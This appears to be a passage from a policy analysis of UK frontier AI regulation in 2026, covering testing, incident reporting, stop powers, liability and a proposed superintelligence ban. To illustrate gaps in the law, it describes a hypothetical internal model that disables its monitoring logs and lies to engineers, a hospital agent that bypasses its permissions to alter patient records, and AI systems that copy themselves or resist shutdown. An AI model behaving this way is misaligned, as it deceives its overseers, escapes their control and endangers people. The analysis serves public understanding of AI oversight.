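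AISI gave a further reason in a letter to the prime minister, dated 29 November, which Byrne quotes. It wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It could not say how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. If a company uses its most capable model to improve the successor for months before releasing it to customers, a regulator that inspects models only at release will see that model after months of such use.

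Internal use is also much harder to police. A regulator can learn about a product on sale from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and press reports, but it would learn about an internal model only from the company, an inspection or a member of staff.

A developer doesn't have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants this to change. Before the October hearing, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it asked the companies whether they should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require it.

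Nobody can yet say what would count as sufficient proof that a model is safe. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out, because testers try only a small share of the situations a model will meet. Gioino reports that a former OpenAI researcher warned at the New York hearing that today's safety fixes may be "duct tape that will fall off later".

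Regulators in other industries have accepted less than proof of safety. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the installation was safe enough to run, and a regulator had to accept it. Frontier developers could write something similar, and an inspector could reject one that was careless or left out an obvious danger. This would be better than having no document, but it would fall well short of the offshore system, where inspectors have decades of accidents to learn from and know roughly what a good safety case looks like. Companies could comply now with a law that required them to submit evidence, but a law that required them to prove a model was safe would become either a ban or a formality, depending on how strictly the regulator read it.

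### When something goes wrong

Britain has no compulsory system for reporting AI incidents, which answers Onwurah's question. The committee wants such a system, and asked the companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication (a model copying itself without permission) and evidence that human control may be failing.

This is probably the easiest of the ten proposals to defend. It needs no agreement on how likely a catastrophe is, costs a company little, and would give the government data it lacks, which would make the other rules easier to write. The difficulty is deciding what companies should report. Models mislead their testers fairly often, sometimes because the testers are trying to make them do so. Officials would be overwhelmed if companies reported every case, but a rule covering only "serious" cases would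 leave each company to decide what was serious. Aviation regulators ask for reports of near misses as well as crashes and try not to punish people for making them. A frontier AI scheme would need a similar approach, or companies would start looking less hard for cases they would have to report.

If AISI's testers conclude that a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees, the developer's view currently prevails. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the government's assessment differs from the developer's. A regulator with the power to stop a model could order the developer to delay the release, limit who can use the model or withdraw it.

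Some peers want an emergency power to stop AI systems. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down data centres and dangerous AI systems when national security was at risk. He called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A regulator using its ordinary power can give reasons, hear the company's reply and wait for an appeal, but a minister facing a live attack has perhaps an hour. The emergency power therefore needs tighter limits on when ministers may use it and for how long.

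Neither power would necessarily stop the model. The committee acknowledges that firms in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. If a model runs in a Texan data centre, a British order might cut off its British customers, but the model would go on running. An agent in Texas can still attack a British hospital. Shutting data centres in Britain would not prevent that, and would also shut down whatever else was running in them. The critics in Kelly's report welcomed protection for national security but thought British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology. Because of that dependence, a stop order would also harm British businesses that lost access to an American model they had built their work around.

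A stop power would still be worth having against a developer that trains or runs models in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, and against any company that wants to keep its British customers. It would be close to useless against an open-weight model once people have downloaded the parameters, because an order to the developer would not stop them from running it.

For that reason the committee treats irreversible release separately and wants stronger safeguards for it. It notes that Chinese developers are producing a growing number of open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released, so systems from abroad could spread widely through the British economy. The 2024 paper expressed less concern about open release. The committee is surely right that such models have to be checked before publication, but the developers it worries about most are in China, where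 a British law would be hard to enforce. Parliament could more easily regulate British companies that host these models or build services on them, but this would not affect the original release.

### Who pays, and who speaks up

The committee also finds the rules on liability and redress inadequate. Someone harmed by an AI system in Britain would usually have to sue for negligence, and prove both that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Both are hard to prove when the company holds the evidence and even its engineers can't fully explain what the model did. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. But lawyers dispute whether it covers software on its own, and it doesn't cover damage to business property, so it would give little help to a company in Hugging Face's position.

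Better liability rules would give developers a reason to be careful even where no one was inspecting them. They would work best for harms of moderate size. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of being sued for one does little to make it more careful.

Whistleblowers come last on the list, although the committee's inquiry began with them. Kokotajlo told MPs that he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public when he worked at OpenAI, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. Koopman reports that Adler also conceded that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. Both men are critics of a former employer, and their accounts concern one company, but the accounts show how much outsiders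 may depend for information on people who have already resigned.

British law protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to health and safety. An engineer worried about an unreleased model might be able to rely on the health and safety ground, but would need a reasonable belief in a danger that experts dispute. A legal duty on developers to report incidents would also help, because an engineer who revealed that a company had failed to report one would be disclosing a clear breach of a legal obligation. But most of the relevant engineers work in the United States, where British employment law would seldom protect them.

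### Five approaches and a duty to prevent harm

The committee doesn't think that filling the gaps one by one would be enough. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once:

1. Targeted laws and regulations for risks that people already know about.
2. A statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.
3. A framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies for individuals.
4. Criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm.
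5. International cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

It calls them interlocking because each has limits on its own, as the summer's incidents show. Hacking is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but the offence depends on intent, and the engineers running those tests do not seem to have intended a break-in. Tougher criminal law would therefore have changed little. A targeted rule against connecting test systems to the internet would have covered Anthropic's mistake, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand. A general duty to prevent harm would apply even though nobody had foreseen the failure.

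The duty is the most ambitious of the five, and its effect would depend on its wording. It could be modelled on health and safety law, which since 1974 has required British employers to protect people from the risks of their work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament set this general duty instead of trying to list every dangerous machine. If a prosecutor shows that an employer left people exposed to a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar duty on developers would avoid part of the problem of proof, because a court would decide whether the company had done what it reasonably could, not whether the model was absolutely safe. The burden of explaining would also fall on the developer, which has the information.

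An unqualified duty to prevent harm would put almost every developer in breach from the start, because almost any general-purpose model will help somebody do something harmful. The word "harm" needs limits too. A duty to prevent deaths and attacks on essential services fits within a narrow bill. Extending it to discrimination, fraud and distress would cover much of what other regulators already do, and it would make little sense to apply such a broad duty only to a handful of companies.

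The committee asks the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together, and says regulation will have to become more flexible to keep up. It says this would help the UK get more out of AI, including an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, because people won't adopt technology they don't trust.

### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

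Suppose a developer is using a new model internally to write code and help train its successor. In the third week, engineers notice that the model has switched off some of the logging they use to monitor it. When they ask it about the missing records, it gives a false explanation. No customer has used the model, and as far as anyone can tell, it has done no damage.

Today the developer doesn't have to report this to anyone in Britain. If the model had leaked personal data, the company might have had to tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours, but a model deceiving the company's engineers triggers no such duty. The voluntary Seoul commitments don't require the company to tell the British government either. It may choose to call AISI, or it may just fix the logging and carry on.

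Under the committee's approach, the developer would have to report the behaviour because it would fall into two of the categories the committee asked companies about, deception and circumventing safeguards. Officials would have a statutory power to access and examine the model, and an independent verifier could check the company's claim to have fixed the problem. Until that check was done, containment rules might require engineers to keep the model away from the internet and from its successor's training. If the company wanted to resume but the testers thought this unsafe, the regulator could order it to wait. If managers decided not to report the incident, an engineer could go to the regulator with legal protection.

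The false explanation might turn out to be an ordinary error rather than deception. A report would then have taken the company a few hours, while a stop order could have lost it weeks of work and a lead over its competitors. A sensible law would therefore set a low threshold for reporting and a high threshold for stop orders.

The regulator's power to stop a model would also depend on where the model was. Inspectors could visit a developer whose staff and servers were in London. If they were in San Francisco, the regulator could threaten the company's British business, but it could not easily inspect the servers or enforce an order to switch them off. The regulator would therefore rely largely on the company's cooperation, as AISI does now.

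### The prime minister's reply

Burnham took up part of this programme on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarises his message as a call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

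Burnham offered four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and policy should aim to get the most good out of AI. Byrne told him they echoed much of the committee's report, and they clearly do on reporting and verification. The principle about intervening could support a power to stop a model, but Burnham didn't say who would intervene or under what law. None of the four covers liability or whistleblowers.

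Byrne then asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham said he had been speaking to them directly, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had become worried enough to want intervention. He described his principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" that would continue through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

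## The cases for a broader law and for a ban on superintelligence

Some parliamentarians think a frontier safety bill is inadequate because it ignores the harm that AI already does to ordinary people. Burnham's four principles would do little for someone whose job application was rejected by screening software. Others object that the bill would let companies keep developing superintelligence, which these critics believe nobody can control. Burnham's principles would not stop a company from trying to build it.

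The Labour MP Alex Sobel supports both a broad AI law and a ban on superintelligence. He presented a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and six days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, called for a broad AI law.

### A law for the whole supply chain

The examples of harm in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) mostly do not require a frontier model. They include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee of MPs and peers spent over a year on its inquiry, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions.

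According to the committee, existing law works badly because people often don't know that an AI system affected a decision about them, and because the system may be too opaque for anyone to explain the result. The law also lets large developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations are often smaller and less able to spot a fault.

The committee wants an AI bill that sorts systems by risk. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that shopping tools and simple administrative tasks would face light requirements. A system with a high risk of violating human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for such risks, in proportion to its role. The Act would state broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice. It would also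 give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified. A single independent regulator would take complaints, monitor harms and punish offenders.

Some uses would be illegal, including subliminal manipulation and software that infers people's emotions. Rijo also quotes the committee as proposing to ban very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. The committee's own summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), doesn't mention this ban. A public consultation would settle the list of prohibitions.

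Lord Holmes's private member's bill is a lighter version of the same idea. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after first reading. In June 2026 he was still asking ministers about the case for a cross-sector law (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His AI authority would mainly coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. The bill would also require businesses that use AI to have an AI officer, responsible for keeping that use safe and non-discriminatory. Read literally, this requirement would cover even a café that writes its menus with a chatbot. The human rights committee's risk tiers avoid this problem.

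Before Labour promised its bill, critics were already complaining that British policy neglected everyday harms. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said the government was focusing too much on catastrophic risk. When Labour described its planned bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", evidence published by UK Parliament included the objection that such a law would offer no meaningful way to manage the effects of systems like ChatGPT.

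### A rejected job application and a refused loan

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The software has learned from past hiring decisions that people with gaps in their CVs rarely get the job, so it gives a low score to a woman who took three years off to look after her children. She receives a rejection email with no explanation.

She may have a claim for indirect sex discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, but she first has to suspect that software was involved and then find enough evidence to persuade a tribunal that the employer has a case to answer. If a machine alone took the decision, data protection law lets her ask for information about it, put her side and have a person look again. But the employer may reply that a recruiter glanced at the ranking before sending the email. The committee therefore wants the law to make clear that the mere presence of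 a "human in the loop" doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

Under the committee's proposals, the employer would have to tell her that it used AI and what for. The supplier would have to check its product for discrimination before selling it, and might need a regulator's approval. She would have one place to complain if she thought something had gone wrong. The proposals would not guarantee her the job, or even an interview, but they would give her a realistic chance of finding out what had happened. Lord Holmes's bill would give her a named officer at the company and a right to know that AI was involved, but no new way to win compensation.

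A narrow bill would not help her. The company that made the ranking software is probably not a frontier developer. Even if the software ran on a frontier model, discrimination is not the kind of public safety risk the bill would cover. The model's developer could meet every duty on biological weapons and cyberattacks even if the model continued to mark mothers down.

Someone refused a loan by an AI system is better protected than a job applicant rejected by one. The Financial Conduct Authority regulates the lender, and the Financial Ombudsman Service can investigate a complaint for free. Job applicants have no equivalent ombudsman. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute listed recruitment and employment among the areas that regulators did not comprehensively monitor. A refused borrower would still benefit from a clearer explanation and from checks on the company that built the scoring system,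 but the gap in protection is much larger in recruitment.

### Whether other laws can deal with these harms

Supporters of a narrow bill reply that other laws should cover other harms, which was also the position of the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper. They have a good case as a matter of drafting. Discrimination in hiring involves thousands of employers and hundreds of software suppliers, and the officials who understand it are not the people who test whether a model can help make a pathogen. Combining the two subjects could also delay both, and Peter Kyle's attempt to include copyright in a "comprehensive" bill is a discouraging precedent.

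But their answer helps the rejected applicant only if Parliament passes the other laws. Parliament has recently moved in the opposite direction on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the right to human review but let organisations automate significant decisions in more circumstances. Ministers have not promised a companion bill on discrimination or redress. Until they do, the critics are right that a narrow bill would leave present harms untouched.

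The government says that much of the protection already exists. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the technology department in November 2025, said that a range of existing rules already applied to AI. In March 2026 she added that Britain already met its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026). That Act binds public authorities but generally not private employers, so it offers more to someone in dispute with the police or a benefits office than to someone applying for a job with a private employer.

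A broad law would also cost money. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and regulators told the human rights committee in February 2026 that new statutory powers would not be enough without more funding and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Without these, the committee's new body could become another understaffed regulator.

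### Why some parliamentarians want a ban

Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent AI under human control. He said it would be able to improve and copy itself and resist being shut down, and called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. If he is right, a duty to manage the risks of superintelligence would be useless, because no safeguard would be good enough.

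The summer's incidents support part of this argument. Developers could not reliably contain the agents they already had, which is a reason to doubt that they could contain far more capable ones. But the incidents don't show that control is impossible in principle, or that anyone is close to building superintelligence.

A ban on superintelligence has a fair amount of support in Parliament. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A former defence secretary argued for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. In a PoliticsHome article, Sobel cited a larger coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but they had backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, which is a weaker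 demand than a ban.

### What the bill would forbid

ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Sobel presented it under the ten minute rule, which gives an MP ten minutes in the Commons to argue for a new bill. MPs often publish the text of such bills only shortly before second reading, so the details below come from ControlAI's draft and could differ from the final text. Pinsent Masons' description of the bill as presented matches the draft on the offences, the monitoring of precursors and the duty to seek a treaty. The definition it quotes differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities".

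The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police as they do their work.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked to develop such a system in Britain would commit a crime, as would anyone who deployed or operated one. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would order the model destroyed. Hoping to do good or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence to a charge of intentional development.

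The draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources**, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who used it, how much they used and, where known, what for.
- **Skills**, meaning an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, such as filtering the training data.
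- **Accelerants**, starting with the automation of AI research. Deliberately pursuing one would carry the same penalties as developing superintelligence.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting the company watch. The home secretary could suspend an activity that risked contributing to superintelligence, or issue an emergency direction lasting up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule. The home secretary could renew the direction after giving Parliament reasons.

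Parts of the draft need more work. For example, section 20 sets a penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection is about how often ministers must review their evidence, and the offence is actually in section 13(9).

### Applying the definition to a model in training

Suppose a developer in London is four months into a six-month training run, and the latest saved copy of the partly trained model is much better at hacking than the company's previous model. To decide whether the finished model will be a superintelligence under the draft, somebody has to predict whether it could overcome the army, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

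No existing test can establish that. The answer would depend on the model's abilities, the tools and money it could get, the number of copies running and the quality of Britain's defences at the time. Engineers can also add to a model's abilities after training by giving it better tools or more practice on particular tasks. A court would struggle to apply the definition to a finished model, and could do little better than guess with a partly trained one.

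The definition is also wide, because it doesn't require the system to act on its own. A hacking tool that disabled police systems might qualify even if a person directed every step. Sobel's earlier proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered only systems that could act "autonomously". In the United States, the definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Testers could measure that performance more easily, but the definition would cover systems that posed no particular danger.

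The draft avoids this problem through its precursor rules, since testers can measure hacking ability during training. If the London developer had designed the run to make the model materially better at carrying out cyberattacks by itself, the law would treat this as helping to develop superintelligence. If the improvement was a side effect of teaching the model to program, the law would presume a substantial risk, and the court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill.

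Frontier models make that kind of improvement all the time, as Narayan's figures on cyber tasks show. Applied strictly, the bill could therefore stop frontier development in Britain long before anyone approached superintelligence. It could also apply to a security company that trained a model to break into its clients' systems to help them fix weaknesses. Some supporters of a ban would accept these consequences, but they go far beyond what the bill's title describes.

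### A first step towards a treaty

The offences would apply only to work done in Britain, so they would miss most frontier development. ControlAI accepts this limit, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The draft would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition with inspections, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year, and report to Parliament annually. A court could check whether the meetings took place, but it would struggle to judge whether a minister had negotiated with enough conviction.

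The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel presented it, saying that a ban wasn't the "right approach", but it was considering narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Baroness Lloyd had said in 2025 that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that ministers had to take the possibility seriously. Uncertainty is a weak reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence alone, because such a ban would do almost no harm if nobody could build it. It is a better reason to oppose the ControlAI draft, whose precursor rules would restrict useful models whether or not superintelligence could be built.

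The clause ministers proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill looks like one of those narrower measures. According to Smith, it would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, while ControlAI's draft has similar inspection powers but limits its offences to Britain.

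## The government's case against a general AI law

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that if Britain passed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, it could find it had "lost access to the frontier models", as Constantin (2026) reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He added that no single country could pass such a law alone, because much of the race is between the United States and China. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he thought those two countries' dominance limited what British legislation could achieve. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

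"Access" can mean two things here. Reynolds seems to have meant market access, the ability of people and firms in Britain to use a model. Officials also worry about testing access, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin, because they fear a new regulator could lead to AISI losing early access to American systems. A company could withdraw either kind without the other, for example by continuing to sell to British customers while refusing to let AISI test its models.

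Reynolds's argument is strongest on security. Officials have used frontier models in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, according to Narayan's written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). In October someone used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites by the estimate Smith quotes. If Britain lost access to the newest models, its defenders would be working with older tools than attackers elsewhere.

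Whether a developer would leave Britain depends on what the law demands. It might well leave a mid-sized market over a rule that delayed every release by six months, but it seems much less likely to leave because it had to tell the government when one of its agents broke into a hospital's computer systems. Reynolds claimed that no one country could pass such a law. Parliament can pass one, so he presumably meant that it wouldn't work. That is a strong objection to a British law meant to slow AI development worldwide, but a weak one to conditions on what companies sell in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament could still set those conditions.

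On 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a fuller account of Britain's weak position in evidence to Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee. He conceded that the lack of leading AI companies in Britain "does limit the policy space" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He proposed that Britain build bargaining power by first securing enough of what it can't make, such as Nvidia's chips, then buying from more suppliers, and then developing its own strengths in areas such as chip design and the life sciences.

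Narayan slightly overstated Britain's weakness when he told MPs that none of the companies was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view", since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. His reasoning suggests that a law could become more practical once the companies need more from Britain. But he hoped Britain would gain much more leverage over the next five years, and his own later figures on cyber tasks suggest that models are improving far too fast to wait that long.

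### Testing without a statute

At the same July hearing, the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked Narayan whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Narayan replied that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain models before release. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could examine closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It had managed this through "state capacity", meaning a team good enough that companies wanted to work with it, and he questioned the need to switch to another mechanism.

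This is the government's best evidence, and Narayan was right to judge the arrangement by its results. He said that AISI had evaluated all the main recent models from those three companies, though he couldn't confirm this for the first generation. Maynard objected that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its work on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that the evaluations were inadequate and offered the committee more detail.

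Narayan and Maynard were partly talking about different things. Narayan was counting the models AISI had seen, while Maynard was asking how well it had been able to examine them. Under a voluntary system, AISI can see many models but examine them poorly, because the company decides how long the testers get.

Narayan himself had called Britain's access to the models "very tenuous". In the autumn, the White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision, according to press reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). In his October statement, Narayan described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access, at the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. By then AISI was evaluating the latest models,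 including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The episode shows that Britain could easily lose voluntary access, but a British statute could not have overruled the White House.

Narayan's question also assumed that Parliament would replace the voluntary system, but Parliament could keep it and create a legal power for use only when a company refused to cooperate. Ministers would probably answer that even an unused power would change the relationship between companies and testers, since engineers may be more candid with a helpful tester than with an official who can fine them.

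### Factory inspectors

In his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan compared AI policy to the regulation of factories two centuries ago. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes "more than simply passing new laws" and that the state needs institutions with deep expertise.

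The argument that expertise has to come first is a good reason not to pass an AI law that nobody is competent to enforce, but a poor reason to have no law. An Act of Parliament created the factory inspectors of 1833 and gave them the right to enter mills and enforce the rules there. AISI has more than a hundred technical specialists but no right of entry. Britain now has a good deal of expertise, and the history suggests that the next step is to give somebody enforcement powers.

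Narayan had a separate reason for putting expertise and defence ahead of control. When Maynard said in July that Britain couldn't stop the release of dangerous models, the minister agreed. He pointed to very capable Chinese models that anyone can download and that are beyond the reach of British law. He said the country therefore had to prepare for "resilience and hardness against these risks, rather than total containment". In October he added that officials were planning how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and exploring how British hardware expertise could help verify companies' claims.

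Defences have a large advantage over regulation because they work regardless of who made the model. A hospital with secure software is safer from a Chinese open-weight model, an American agent that has escaped from a test and an ordinary criminal. But this is a better argument for spending money on defences than for deciding against legislation, since ministers could do both. It also applies much better to cyberattacks than to biological ones. Engineers can patch a computer system in a day, but there is no equivalent way to protect a population from a new pathogen.

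Maynard also quoted a government-backed report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warned that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Narayan said this was one of several scenarios and had a low probability, but that he took it very seriously because the harm would be so great. The interventions he listed were studying the models, investing in AI and strengthening the country's defences, none of which would oblige a developer to do anything.

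### Laws for particular harms

Ministers are willing to legislate on AI when they can identify a specific harm. In October Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to have announced a social media ban for under-16s. At the July hearing Kate Dearden, then a business minister, said the government had just opened a consultation on how employers use technology to monitor workers and make decisions about them, with options ranging from statutory guidance to regulation. This could help some of the workers the Joint Committee on Human Rights was worried about, though monitoring staff is a different issue from rejecting job applicants.

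Regulating by use can also mean relaxing rules. Blair McDougall, another business minister, told the same hearing that a planned Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill would let regulators run "sandboxes", where firms test new technology under adapted rules. He said they could be used for clinical trials and self-steering ships. A general AI law would fit both cases badly, because experts in ship safety know little about drug trials.

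A great advantage of a law against a particular harm is that everyone can tell what it forbids. Courts can recognise a fake intimate image, for example. Parliament can also see whether the ban is working, because the offence recurs and the police can count the cases. The approach is much less suited to a disaster that might happen only once. It is reasonable to wait for a new kind of fraud to emerge before legislating, but not to wait for an engineered pandemic.

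Ministers have so far relied on asking AI companies to control those dangers. "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," Narayan told them in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The companies made much the same promise at the Seoul summit in 2024, and a narrow bill would make that promise a legal duty.

### How far ministers agree

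Narayan has been more careful than Reynolds to leave room for a law. In July he told MPs he was "not at all ruling out" putting AISI's access on a statutory footing. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and in a written statement that day he said Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks.

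Reynolds could accept almost all of this, since "wherever necessary" creates no commitment until someone decides what is necessary. But the two ministers seem to differ on compulsory testing. Narayan left the question open and said the answer should depend on which mechanism gets Britain the best access to models. Reynolds called a legal duty counter-productive, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin cites. Narayan's position is easier to defend because evidence could change it. If companies began refusing AISI access, he would have reason, by his own test, to support a statute.

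The dispute extends beyond the two of them. A week before Reynolds's interview, the prime minister called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. Days before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said that testing before release should become the norm. Neither proposed a British statute, so Reynolds did not contradict them directly, but he ruled out the most obvious way to achieve what they wanted.

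### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The government thinks legislation is necessary in one area, cyber security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 rules that require essential services such as hospitals, energy companies and water suppliers to protect their computer systems. It extends them to large data centres, to firms that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and to large and medium-sized firms that run other organisations' IT, as a minister explained in a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

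On 12 October ministers said they were considering how the bill could deal better with AI cyberattacks and with loss of control, meaning AI systems that evade human oversight. A week later they tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says its purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The powers in it sound broader than that. According to Smith, a critic, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

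The bill covers AI developers mainly through their customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the developer could count as a "critical supplier", a category for firms whose failure could disrupt an essential service. This could apply even to the developer of an open-weight model, who may not know who is using it. In August it was unclear whether the bill would otherwise cover chatbots, so Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its list of digital services. The explanatory note in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) says she wanted to find out whether the definition covered large language models.

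The bill's reporting rules apply to cyber incidents in general. An organisation would have to send its regulator a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. Data centres, digital services and IT providers would also have to warn customers likely to have been harmed. The rules cover significant security breaches even if the service keeps running. This matters for AI agents, which can access systems without authorisation and without disrupting them. In October ministers were still considering how to treat near misses.

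Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow the amendment. Companies will need those rules to know how regulators decide that a model is critical, who does the testing and how much a developer must hand over. The government has also promised to share information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Officials could therefore warn the US government about a faulty American model, but the list excludes Japan and South Korea.

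The bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

### An AI agent in a hospital

An AI agent managing a hospital trust's beds might, while trying to clear a backlog, find a way round its permissions and start changing discharge dates in patients' records. If the incident was serious enough to qualify, the trust would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of noticing it and send a full report within 72 hours. At present the government could only ask for access to the model or for tests. Under the new clause it could examine the model, or order its developer to test it, and find out whether other hospitals face the same risk.

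That works if the developer counts as a critical supplier. But hospitals often buy such agents from a software firm, which pays a frontier developer in San Francisco for the underlying model. As introduced in 2025, the bill let regulators designate only firms that supplied an essential service directly. Here that would be the software firm, which can't retrain the model. Unless the new clause and the rules made under it also cover indirect suppliers, they will exclude the company best able to fix the fault.

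The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposals would require a developer to report a model that switched off its own logging during internal use. The cyber bill probably wouldn't require this report, because no essential service would depend on the model yet.

### How the clause compares with a narrow bill

The clause would give the government some of the powers that supporters of a narrow bill want, but it is designed around the services that need protecting rather than the companies that build the models.

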